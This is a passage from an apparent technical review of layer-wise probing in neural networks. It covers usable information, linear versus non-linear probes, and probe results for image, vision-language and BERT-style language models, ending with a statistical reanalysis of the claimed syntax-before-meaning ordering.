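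Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext and the plaintext hold the same information for anyone with unlimited computing power, but a reader who cannot break the encryption learns nothing until someone decrypts the message.

The data processing inequality fails for linear probes because its proof requires a predictor that can apply the network's next layer before predicting. A non-linear layer followed by a linear probe is usually not a linear function of the earlier activation, so it falls outside the class of linear probes. A purely linear layer followed by a linear probe is still linear, so such a layer cannot create linearly usable information. Any increase in what linear probes can extract from a layer's full output must therefore come from the network's non-linear steps.

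The definition of V-information assumes the best predictor in the class, which a researcher with few labelled examples may not find. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) therefore proposes a measure that depends on the amount of training data. With very few examples, a probe trained on BERT's vectors overfitted and predicted labels less well than the label frequencies alone. As the data grow, the measure approaches V-information. Description length, covered in a later section, also takes the amount of training data into account.

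### XOR, measured in bits

The four points in the first section that no line could separate are an example of exclusive or (XOR). Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the inputs determine it completely, so the mutual information between the inputs and the label is 1 bit.

A linear probe gives each input the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it into a probability. For any weights, the class containing (0, 0) and (1, 1) has the same average score as the class containing (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is b + (w₁ + w₂)/2. The probe therefore can't raise one class's average score without raising the other's by the same amount. It performs best with w₁, w₂ and b all set to zero, which gives each class a probability of 50% for every input. Its cross-entropy is then 1 bit, and the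 linearly usable information is 0.

Now a hidden unit computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. This is the logical function AND. A probe that reads x₁, x₂ and a can use the score

10 × (x₁ + x₂ − 2a) − 5

which is 5 when the label is 1 and −5 when it is 0. The cross-entropy drops to about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as desired.

| Measure | Inputs only | Inputs and AND unit |
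|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Linearly usable information | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 75% | 100% |

The 75% accuracy is consistent with the 0 bits because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A classifier that answers 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5 gets three of the four cases right. Its one mistake, (1, 1), is the point farthest from its boundary, where a linear probe is most confident. With the score 2 × (x₁ + x₂) − 1, the probe assigns a probability of 73% to the correct answer in the other three cases but only 5% in this one. Its average cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for assigning 50% to each answer.

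Accuracy and cross-entropy can therefore give different results for where a network first encodes a feature. A 60% accuracy threshold, like the one Reblitz-Richardson used, could place XOR at the input if the classifier is trained for accuracy, while usable information places it at the AND unit.

### A date for a change of format

In the XOR example, the feature was present from the start, and only its format changed. Training linear probes on each layer shows where such changes occur, but the layer identified depends on the class of probe.

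*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The study probed a transformer that processes sequences of measurements for properties such as volatility, with four possible labels. Probes with a hidden layer reached 91–99% accuracy at the embedding and hardly improved afterwards. Linear probes started at about 30–42%, not far above the chance rate of 25%, and gained up to 34.5 percentage points at the network's own MLP. Volatility therefore seems to emerge at the embedding when the probe has a hidden layer, but after the MLP when the probe is linear. The paper gives more weight to the linear result because the model's output stage is also linear.

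In other cases, the class of probe matters less. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used linear and non-linear probes to measure how well models track a viewpoint described in text. The non-linear probes scored higher, but in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores for both kinds rose up to layer 20 and then declined.

A more flexible probe can also do worse. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations such as "left of" in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A non-linear probe extracted more than a linear one in the early layers, but its advantage was gone by layer 10. On lists of the words in each caption, the non-linear probe scored 0.218 on the study's measure of spatial information, and the linear probe scored 0.359. In theory, a larger class of probes can only help, but a probe with more weights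 may need more examples than the researcher has.

### The case for linear probes, and against

The main argument for linear probes is that the next layer, like the probe, begins by multiplying the activation by a weight matrix. A linear probe therefore shows roughly at which layer a feature becomes available to later layers through that one multiplication.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, generalized this argument into the rule that a probe should have the same form as the component that takes the activation as input. By this rule, a linear probe is right for the final layer of a language model, where a matrix and a softmax produce the output, but not for an attention head, which compares pairs of words.

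Researchers built a probe that works like an attention head and trained it to predict the syntax trees of English sentences. They estimated that these trees contain 31.2 bits of information on average. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's layer 7, while a more restricted version, similar to earlier syntactic probes, extracted 23 bits at best. However, BERT's own attention heads did not produce weights resembling syntax trees, so the 28.0 bits measure how much such a head could extract rather than how much any head in BERT does.

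Linear probes are also less able than non-linear ones to learn the task themselves. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a non-linear probe ranked the correct colour of an object among its top ten answers 82–88% of the time across six language models. But it did at least as well on a control task that it could solve only by memorising. Without the control, the colour would have counted as decodable in all six models.

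The argument against linear probes is that networks store some features nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues' survey lists several examples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers used in addition in a spiral, and one type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells. How much this matters depends on the probe's task. A linear classifier can pick out each of seven points on a circle, but a linear regression that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 fails around Sunday and Monday, which are adjacent on the circle but numbered 7 and 1. With concentric shells, even a linear classifier fails, because no hyperplane separates a shell from the one around it.

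Whether a model represents a fact linearly may also depend on how common the fact is in the training data. Lee and colleagues report that a linear map could predict a model's representation of a capital from that of its country, but could not predict its representation of a chief executive from that of the company. Pairings of companies and chief executives occur less often in the training data, but earlier work had found that models learned both relations well. A linear sweep could therefore find common facts and miss rare ones that the model has also learned.

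### How much of its input each layer keeps

The proof that language models preserve their input does not apply to convolutional networks for images, which reduce the size of their activations from layer to layer and often set negative values to zero. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of its input each layer keeps in nine such networks. They trained a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from the layer's output, then calculated R², which here measures a form of linearly usable information.

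In seven of the networks, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position, the decoder could reconstruct nearly all the variation in the first layer's input but only 10–40% of the variation in the last layer's. Compression, the number of dimensions the input patches actually occupy divided by the number of output channels, predicted reconstruction more consistently than depth did. Four layers of ResNet-50 with identical dimensions had R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the second compressed its input only half as much as the first and third. Training made surprisingly little difference. In 10 of 13 trained networks, including versions trained on smaller sets of images, the layers on average kept slightly less of their input than layers with random weights.

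Alain and Bengio found that the image category becomes easier to decode with depth in networks that also include ResNet-50. The two findings are compatible, because a layer can discard most of the variation in its input and still keep what distinguishes a lion from a zebra. A low R² also does not prove that a layer has lost the information the decoder failed to recover. In the layers that compress most, larger non-linear decoders recovered more, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

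### Why linear structure peaks in the middle

Experiments most often find the clearest linear structure in a language model's middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes for properties including truthfulness, persuasion and refusal worked best at layer 15. Studies that found non-linear forms found them most often in the last layer. Yet theory gives some reason to expect linear structure at the end of the model, where the last activation goes straight into a matrix and a softmax. Lee and colleagues describe proofs that training with cross-entropy encourages a linear arrangement there, and they list the middle-layer peak as an open problem. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes a more general theory that linear readouts succeed in deep networks because of the constraints of the architecture.

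Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, probed a 24-layer speech model for which of 76 words a recording contained. Linear probes did best in the middle layers. One possible explanation, which they propose, is that features become easier to separate with depth while the total information declines. As a check, they also used all the layers after the probed one as the probe, training them on the same task. At every layer, this larger probe extracted more information about the word than a linear probe did, so that information had not first arisen in the middle.

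In decoder-only language models, a decline in probe accuracy in the later layers must come from a change in the feature's format, not lost information, because the activations at each token still determine the text. It is unclear why training would make a feature harder to read just before the output. Some features also follow the opposite pattern. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, the identity of the input token was hardest to decode around the middle of the network, then became easier to decode before getting harder again near the end.

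## Layer-by-layer measurements in image and vision-language models

### Object categories in ResNet-50

Alain and Bengio found that probe error in ResNet-50 fell at almost every block. They took a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories and trained a probe on the output of each of its 16 blocks to predict the same categories. A probe on the input misclassified 99% of new images, hardly better than guessing. The error fell to 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77% at the eighth block, where the network switches to a coarser grid with more channels.

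Each probe took one pooled number per channel as input, so the number of inputs rose from 256 after the first block to 2,048 at the end. This increase cannot explain the whole curve, because the number of channels stays at 1,024 from the eighth block to the thirteenth while the error falls from 77% to 51%. Alain and Bengio did not identify a single layer where the categories emerge, and their curve has no obvious jump. The error falls most at the fourteenth block, by ten percentage points, but it also falls by eight points at each of two other blocks.

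Probe error can also fall from layer to layer without any training, as it did in Alain and Bengio's untrained network for handwritten digits. The largest drop came at the first ReLU, a non-linear step that sets negative values to zero. A falling curve therefore counts as evidence of learning only after comparison with an untrained network.

Object categories are easiest to read at the end of ResNet-50 because the network finishes with a linear classifier, so it is trained to make the categories linearly separable at that point. The training objective doesn't require earlier layers to make partial progress, and the regularity of the improvement surprised Alain and Bengio. One likely explanation is that the network has a fixed number of steps to get from pixels to separable categories, and its additive design lets each block build on the output of earlier ones.

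Other features have no such end point. The outline of a sofa or its distance from the camera may help the network recognise the sofa, but after that, keeping these features easy to decode no longer helps. Such features could become easier to decode over several layers and then harder in later ones.

### Edges and depth in a vision transformer

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) found this pattern for edges and depth in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 layers and 86 million parameters that was trained only to classify images. The probes took as input the 768 numbers for one image patch at a time. The edge probes predicted whether the patch overlapped an object boundary that most human annotators had marked. Their dataset had 500 photographs, with 200 used for training and 200 for testing, and about a third of the patches contained a boundary. The depth probes predicted the average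 distance from the camera to the surfaces in the patch. Sanghavi trained these on 675 indoor scenes and tested them on 654.

The score for edges is average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks boundary patches above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.34. The score for depth is the average error in metres, so lower is better.

| Layer | Edges, trained network | Edges, random weights | Depth error, trained network | Depth error, random weights |
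|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.127 | 1.195 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 1.076 | – |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 | 1.111 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 | 1.094 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 | 1.122 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 | 1.091 |

Edges and depth both become easier to decode over successive layers, then harder. At layer 12, edges are hardly more decodable than in a network with random weights. A probe on the random network predicts depth better than a constant guess does, probably because the nearby floor tends to appear at the bottom of a picture, and even an untrained transformer receives the position of each patch.

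Sanghavi uses the peak rule, which places edges at layer 5 and depth at layer 8, and concludes that the network processes local structure before the layout of the whole scene, much as the visual cortex does. The peaks are weak evidence for this. The reported depth error is identical at layers 5 and 8, and a second error measure differs by only 2 millimetres between them. With small neural networks as probes instead of linear ones, edges peak at layers 6 to 7 and depth at layer 6, so edges no longer peak before depth.

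The rise of the two curves is better evidence that edges come before depth. By layer 3, the edge probe had made 96% of its total improvement over layer 0, and the depth probe only 20%. The depth probe nearly caught up at layer 4, where its error was 0.887 metres. Edges seem to come first in this network, but by about one layer instead of three.

The non-linear probes had about 197,000 parameters, 257 times as many as the linear ones, yet they predicted depth less accurately, with a lowest error of 0.920 metres compared with 0.875. On edges, their average precision was slightly lower, although they classified more patches correctly at the standard cut-off. Sanghavi takes this as a sign that a linear probe captures nearly all the information that can be read out. The results do show that depth is linearly decodable, but the non-linear probes probably did worse because they overfitted to a few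 hundred scenes, so the comparison cannot rule out additional non-linear information.

Sanghavi also tested whether depth lies along a single direction in the activations. If w is the linear probe's weight vector and ŵ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the operation

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

removes the component of the activation h that lies along w. This raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Removing one of ten random directions changed it by less than 2% at four of the five layers with published figures, and by 9% at layer 0.

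This large difference provides only limited evidence. The probe computes w·h + b, and w·h′ is always zero, so after the removal the same probe predicts b for every patch. Its error then depends on how far b is from the true depths. A new probe might still find depth in the remaining 767 dimensions. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows what the probe relies on, not that the network uses depth to classify images.

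A second experiment used 20 pairs of images with very different depths. At one layer, Sanghavi replaced the first image's component along w with the second's, then measured how far the depth estimates from probes at later layers moved towards the second image's depth. A change at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. A change at layer 1 kept only 12% of its effect at layer 2. Sanghavi infers that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer instead of just carrying it forward. Alternatively, the change may persist, but each layer's probe may register only part of it because it reads a slightly different direction.

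### Texture

de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, studied 5,640 photographs in 47 texture categories, such as "braided". They used four networks: VGG-19, which is convolutional; the image encoder of CLIP; DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images without labels; and iGPT, a transformer that learns to predict an image piece by piece. They trained linear probes on 80% of the photographs and tested them on the rest, where guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Accuracy was highest at the deep layer in VGG-19, CLIP and DINOv2, and at the middle layer in iGPT. Because they probed only one early, one middle and one deep layer in each network, these results give no more than a rough position.

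They also made three synthetic versions of every photograph. The first was a pattern of black and white squares that matched a single statistic of the original, the second was a grayscale texture that kept more of the structure, and the third kept the colours and most of the local detail. Probes trained on the photographs failed to classify the synthetic versions.

In all three transformers, however, photographs with similar activations mostly had grayscale and colour copies with similar activations too, so the networks had kept the connection between a photograph and its copies. A probe for "braided" can evidently learn a rule that works on photographs but fails on other braided patterns. In that case, the layer sweep shows the layer at which "braided" becomes decodable for photographs, but not for other images.

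Probes for other features transfer much better. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes to separate objects from their backgrounds in natural images, then tested them on images with the same outlines but random textures or colours inside. For one model, BEiT-3-L, these probes were 98.6% accurate, compared with 99.7% for probes trained on the altered images. But the task was easy, since a baseline that used only area reached 94.4%.

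### Is the last layer the best one?

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) probed five vision transformers for ImageNet categories. In four of them, accuracy increased up to the last layer, as it had in ResNet-50, although they were trained differently: ViT on category labels, BEiT and MAE to fill in hidden patches, and DINOv2 to match its outputs for different views of the same image. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of the fifth model, AIM, which is trained to predict the next patch from the earlier ones, as a language model is trained to predict the next token. Skean and colleagues argue that this kind of training, more than the difference between images and text, causes the middle peak common in language models. The middle peak for texture in iGPT, which is also trained to predict what comes next, is consistent with their explanation.

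Together with Sanghavi's results, this suggests that edges become decodable first, then depth, and that decoding of object categories keeps improving through the last layer. Probes also decode texture categories best in late layers, at least in networks that don't predict the next piece of the image. But none of these studies measured all four features in the same network with the same rule, so it is unclear whether texture becomes decodable before or after object category.

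*Perception Encoder* (2025) seems to contradict the finding that the last layer is usually best. Its largest model has 50 layers and about 1.9 billion parameters and, like CLIP, was trained to match images with captions. The study tested each layer's features on many tasks, but not with linear probes. To test question answering about images, for example, it connected each layer to a language model and trained the combination, and to test object detection, it trained a separate detection network. For most tasks, the best layer came before the last one, and performance often fell steeply in the last few layers. The last layer was nearly useless for finding the object that a phrase describes.

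The layers also differed when the encoder itself continued to train. Connecting the language model to layer 47 instead of layer 50 raised the average score for reading text, charts and documents from 56.6 to 65.9, but slightly lowered the captioning score, from 116.7 to 115.7. The difference makes sense because the encoder was originally trained to match whole images with captions. In the study, the drop in the last layers was smaller for tasks closer to the original training.

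The two findings are compatible because ImageNet categories are close to what most image models learn to distinguish, while locating an object or reading a chart is not. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used nearly 90,000 linear probes across 15 vision transformers and 18 image datasets. They compared accuracy at the last layer's output with accuracy at the best place they probed. For a mid-sized DINOv2 model, the last layer identified flower species with 99.6% accuracy, and the best place was only 0.1 percentage points higher. On rough drawings from the game Quickdraw, the last layer reached 59.6%, and the best place was 8.4 points higher. Across the 18 datasets, the improvement tended to be larger when the last layer was less accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87).

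In another test, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs of ten kinds of object and tested them on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged versions. Probes worked best at earlier layers when the damage was more severe. The network and the kinds of object stayed the same, so the best layer for detecting a feature depends partly on the images used in the test.

A layer number also doesn't specify which part of the layer a study probed. Odonnat and colleagues compared eight places in every layer, including the outputs of attention, the MLP and the steps inside the MLP. The output of the whole layer, which most sweeps use, was the best choice for only 5.9% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. In 64.8% of them, the best place was inside the MLP, just after its non-linear step. The vectors there usually contain more numbers for a probe to use. Odonnat and colleagues also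 chose the best place by its score on the test images, which exaggerates its advantage somewhat.

Further training can also change which layer is best. *Perception Encoder* trained its encoder together with a language model on 70 million examples, then repeated the sweep. The last layer was now the best for every group of language tasks, including locating objects from a description, a task that was not in the additional data. The study concludes that the useful features already existed in the middle of the network and that the training moved them to the end.

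### Typical colours in grayscale images

Training an image encoder as part of a VLM can also make its features harder to decode. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) showed this in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, using the typical colour of an object. Ordinary colour is visible in the pixels, so decoding it reveals little about what a network has learned. Chen and colleagues converted their images to grayscale and evened out the brightness, so that a probe that predicts "yellow" for a banana must use something other than the colour in the picture.

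Their dataset has 708 kinds of object, with up to five images of each, and ten possible colours. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all patches and trained a linear probe to predict colour. They split the data by kind of object, so a probe tested on bananas had no bananas in its training data and had to rely on features that bananas share with other yellow things. Always guessing white, the most common colour, gives 14% accuracy.

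In tests of five image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, the best layer of each reached between 40% and 44% accuracy, about 33 to 40 percentage points lower than with colour images. Accuracy mostly rose from the early to the middle layers, and in some encoders it dropped again near the end. The drop was clearest in MAE, perhaps because its last layers specialise in reconstructing hidden patches. Larger models did better. The best layer of DINOv2 reached 41.8% in a version with 22 million parameters and 48.0% in one with 1.1 billion.

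Chen and colleagues also converted pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, to grayscale to check that no trace of the real colours had survived. Probes could hardly predict the altered colour, but they could still predict the object's typical colour.

A second set of probes identified which of the 708 kinds of object an image showed. Layers that were good at this also tended to be good at predicting colour. In the later layers of four encoders, the predicted colour matched the typical colour of the predicted object in about 55–65% of cases. This suggests that much of the colour information comes from recognising the object. Texture or material could also help, since grayscale images preserve both.

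### From the vision tower to the language model

Chen and colleagues then probed for both features in three VLMs. For each, they compared the original image encoder with the version inside the finished VLM, which they call the vision tower. They also probed the language model at the positions that hold the image, again averaging over them. All results are for grayscale images and the best layer in each part.

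| Model and feature | Original encoder | Vision tower in the VLM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, colour | 43.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| Molmo, object | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl, colour | 43.0% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl, object | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| PaliGemma, colour | 43.3% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| PaliGemma, object | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, training the VLM made colour and object identity much harder to read from the vision tower, but probes on the language model recovered 80% to 88% of the loss in each case. In Molmo, colour returned to near its original level at the first layer of the language model, while object identity continued to improve in later layers. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery for object identity came earlier, in the component that converts the tower's output into input for the language model. PaliGemma hardly changed,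 so building a VLM does not inevitably cause the loss.

The language model could not have supplied the missing information. It receives information about the image only through the vision tower, and with blank images the probes did little better than always guessing the most common label. By the data processing inequality, the tower's output must still have contained the information, even where the probe for object identity was right only 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the change as reformatting the information rather than removing it.

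The probe may have missed object identity because the tower stores it in a form that no linear classifier can read, or because each patch holds it in a simple form that averaging over patches destroys. The component that follows the tower in mPLUG-Owl receives the patches separately, so averaging would not affect it. Probes on individual patches could help distinguish these explanations.

When a probe's accuracy falls and then rises again across layers, it is hard to say that the feature emerges at a single point. Suppose the accuracy of a probe for object identity passes 50% in the middle of a vision tower, drops to 10% at its end and passes 50% again inside the language model. The feature emerges in the tower if we use the first crossing, in the language model if we use the last, and possibly in either if we use the peak. A researcher who probes only the language model would conclude that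 the feature emerges there, even though the vision tower had already computed it.

If a feature is easy to read in several separate ranges of layers, reporting a single layer leaves out all but one of them. The second rise in probe accuracy shows that the feature has returned to a readable format, not that the network has computed it again. An accurate description of Molmo and mPLUG-Owl would give the ranges where the feature is decodable and the gap between them.

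### How a question changes the representation of an object

Some features of an image depend on the question being asked about it. In a picture with a red heart and a green triangle, the heart is relevant to "How many shapes are red?" but not to "How many shapes are green?". Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the activations for an object encode its relevance to the question. They used two VLMs, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, and put the question before the image because the image's activations could not depend on a question that came after it.

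The researchers generated images of three objects, each with its own colour and shape, and aligned the objects with the image patches so that each object's activations were easy to isolate. The questions asked how many objects had some property, whether any did, or what was on a given side of another object. For each layer and type of question, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 images to predict whether an object was relevant to the question. Half the objects were relevant, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

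With the question included, accuracy started near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Song and colleagues then repeated the sweep, replacing the question with an empty text, a description of the objects in the picture, or a description of objects that were not there. In all three cases, accuracy stayed near 50% in every layer.

The empty text controls for accidental patterns in the labels. If red objects had been relevant more often than blue ones, a probe could have beaten 50% without any question. The two descriptions show that mentioning objects isn't enough to produce the effect. These controls give good evidence that the question itself changes how the model represents the objects. Song and colleagues also changed the models' answers by directly altering this part of the activations.

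The question affects other features later in the network. Song and colleagues computed a direction for each colour and shape, such as "red" or "heart", by averaging the activations of all objects that had it and subtracting the average for all objects. They then measured how far an object's activation extended along each direction. When a question picked out an object by its position, the object's activation extended further along the directions for its own colour and shape, although the question had mentioned neither. This began in the late layers, several layers after probes could first tell which object was relevant. Activations changed much less along the directions for colours and shapes that were not in the picture.

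The order suggests that the model first marks the relevant object and then strengthens the properties the answer may depend on. It also means that a sweep for an object's colour can give different results with different questions, even with the same image and model. Studies of VLMs that read the text first therefore need to report the prompt along with the layer.

### When image features take the form of language features

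The language model in a VLM receives image features from another network. Linear probes can detect these features in any linear format, because each probe learns its own directions. They do not show whether image features are encoded along the same directions as words. Researchers have tested this with other methods.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and trained only a linear map between them. Because the language model could not adapt to images, the map had to turn image features into inputs the language model could already use. The combined model worked reasonably well. On one test of whether objects are present in a picture, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for an early version of LLaVA, a VLM whose language model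 had been trained further.

To compare image features with language features, Venhoff and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. Other researchers had trained these autoencoders on Gemma's activations for text. If the autoencoders could also rebuild the activations at the image positions accurately from few directions, the image would be in a form that the language model already used for text. For every layer, Venhoff and colleagues measured the accuracy and the number of directions used on 5,000 examples. For 1,000 examples, they also had another AI model judge whether the descriptions of the most active directions matched the picture.

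All three measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the autoencoders reconstructed the image activations poorly, and their most active directions were less likely to match the picture. In the colour study, by contrast, probes on Molmo could decode an object's typical colour at the first layer of the language model. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models differ and Molmo's language model had been trained on images. But both could hold in a single network if a feature is linearly decodable as soon as it enters the language model and takes the same form as the corresponding language feature only many layers later.

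In *Bridging the Modality Gap in KV-Cache Communication via Visually Conditioned Planning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) mapped the attention keys and values that Qwen3-VL, a VLM, stores for each token to those of Qwen3, a language model that cannot process images. For text, the two models' keys and values were already very similar, scoring 0.95 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For images, the VLM's keys and values scored only 0.34 and 0.59 against the language model's keys and values for text, and training a small network to convert them did not help.

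Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict properties such as shape and colour in computer-generated scenes. In the VLM's own keys and values, accuracy averaged 64% over all layers and reached 98–99% in the deep ones. After conversion, it averaged 49% and reached 81% in the deep layers. The conversion therefore made some of the information harder for the probes to read, even though it worked well enough for text.

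Image and language models develop partly similar features even when trained separately. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) gave 1,000 photographs to DINOv2 models and their captions to separate language models, including BLOOM and OpenLLaMA. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear regression that predicted one model's activations from the other's. They scored each pair by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on photographs and captions not used in the fit. The correlation was low for the earliest layers of both models and highest in the middle to late layers.

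The models seem to share mostly the content of the scene. Converting the photographs to grayscale or rotating them by 15 degrees did not reduce the scores. Removing the background lowered them, and removing the objects lowered them further. Scrambling the words of the captions made a large difference when He and colleagues predicted language activations from image activations, but not in the other direction.

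The layers that match also depend on the direction of the prediction. Early layers of a language model could predict late layers of an image model, but early layers of an image model predicted every layer of a language model poorly. He and colleagues suggest that language models move away from surface form more quickly. A simpler explanation for much of the difference may be that a caption already names the objects in the picture, so the earliest language layers contain in readable form information that an image model needs most of its layers to compute.

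## Layer-by-layer measurements in language models

Language software used to work in stages, first tagging each word's part of speech, then parsing the sentence, then working out who did what to whom. In 2019, two groups probed BERT and concluded that its layers follow roughly the same order, although BERT is trained mainly to fill in hidden words, without grammatical labels. Three years later, Niu and colleagues reanalysed the published numbers and judged the evidence inconclusive. Researchers have since looked for a similar order in much larger models.

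### Surface, syntax and meaning in BERT

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) probed the 12-layer version of BERT with ten tasks: two on the surface of the sentence, three on its syntax and five on its meaning. Each probe read the vector of a special token that starts BERT's input and gathers information from the whole sentence. The paper reports the probes' accuracies as percentages.

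| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which words occur | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntax | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of main phrases | Syntax | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | Syntax | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
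| Tense | Meaning | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | Meaning | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Object singular or plural | Meaning | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced | Meaning | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Two clauses swapped | Meaning | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the upper layers. They also probed a copy of BERT with random weights. From layer 6 onward, sentence length was easier to decode from the random network than from the trained one, and by layer 12 the difference was 21 percentage points. Training evidently made sentence length harder to decode in the upper layers.

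Two of their other experiments fit the three-part order less well. In the first, they grouped the vectors of short phrases into ten clusters and checked whether the clusters matched phrase types, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. The match was best at layer 1 and about half as good by layer 7, even though phrase type is a syntactic property.

The second experiment hid a verb and trained probes to predict whether it was singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the singular noun "cabinet" could mislead a probe into predicting a singular verb. In sentences without misleading nouns, accuracy was already 91% at layer 1 and peaked at 96% at layer 8. In sentences with four of them, it was 20% at layer 1 and peaked at 49% at layer 9. Since there are only two possible answers, 20% accuracy means that the probes usually predicted the number of the misleading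 nouns instead. If a feature counted as encoded once accuracy reached 60%, the verb's number would therefore count as encoded from layer 1 in the easy sentences and at no layer in the hardest ones.

### Edge probing and the sentence about Toronto

Tenney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with edge probing, which puts different linguistic tasks into a single format. The probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For part of speech, the text is one word. For coreference, it is two expressions, such as "the senator" and "she", and the probe predicts whether they refer to the same person. The probe never receives the rest of the sentence, so any information it has about the context must come from BERT.

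Edge probes combine the tokens in each span of text using learned attention weights and pass the result through a small neural network, so they are not linear. A good score therefore shows that a small network can extract the label, which is a weaker result than showing that a linear probe can.

The expected layer is the average layer at which a cumulative probe improves. In the 24-layer version of BERT, it was lowest for part of speech, followed by constituents (the phrases that make up a sentence), dependencies (grammatical links between pairs of words), semantic roles and coreference. Information about syntax was concentrated in fewer layers than information about meaning. For two of the tasks that depend most on meaning, including classifying the relation between two things, the probes gave nearly equal weight to every layer.

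For many tasks, the cumulative probes improved most in layers 1 to 7, while a probe with access to all layers gave the most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that simple cues are enough to guess many examples in the early layers, while difficult examples need later layers.

The probes' predictions for a single sentence can also change across the layers of the 12-layer version of BERT. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classify Toronto as a place, then identify it as the thing being "smoked", and finally reclassify it as an organisation, which is correct because Toronto here is a team. The probes usually identify the type of a name before its semantic role, but here they identify the role first. In another sentence, "China Today" is the name of a television network. The probes initially treat "today" as an ordinary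 noun giving a date, and they correct both its part of speech and its meaning only in later layers.

Tenney and colleagues chose these sentences from a set that the probes found difficult, so the examples show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. The examples also don't show that the semantic role caused the change in Toronto's label. Separate probes predicted the two labels, and both changes could result from something else that BERT computed in between.

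### The reanalysis

Both teams had judged the order by looking at their results. Niu and colleagues tested it statistically. They numbered the three groups of tasks in the table 1 to 3 and computed Kendall's τ between these numbers and each task's best layer. The correlation was moderate, at 0.596, but fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks.

In the table, both surface tasks peak before all the others, which accounts for most of the correlation. Among the 15 possible pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in eight, earlier in three and at the same layer in four. When Niu and colleagues instead assigned every task to a different layer, choosing the assignment with the best overall accuracy, the correlation between syntax and meaning fell to just 0.049.

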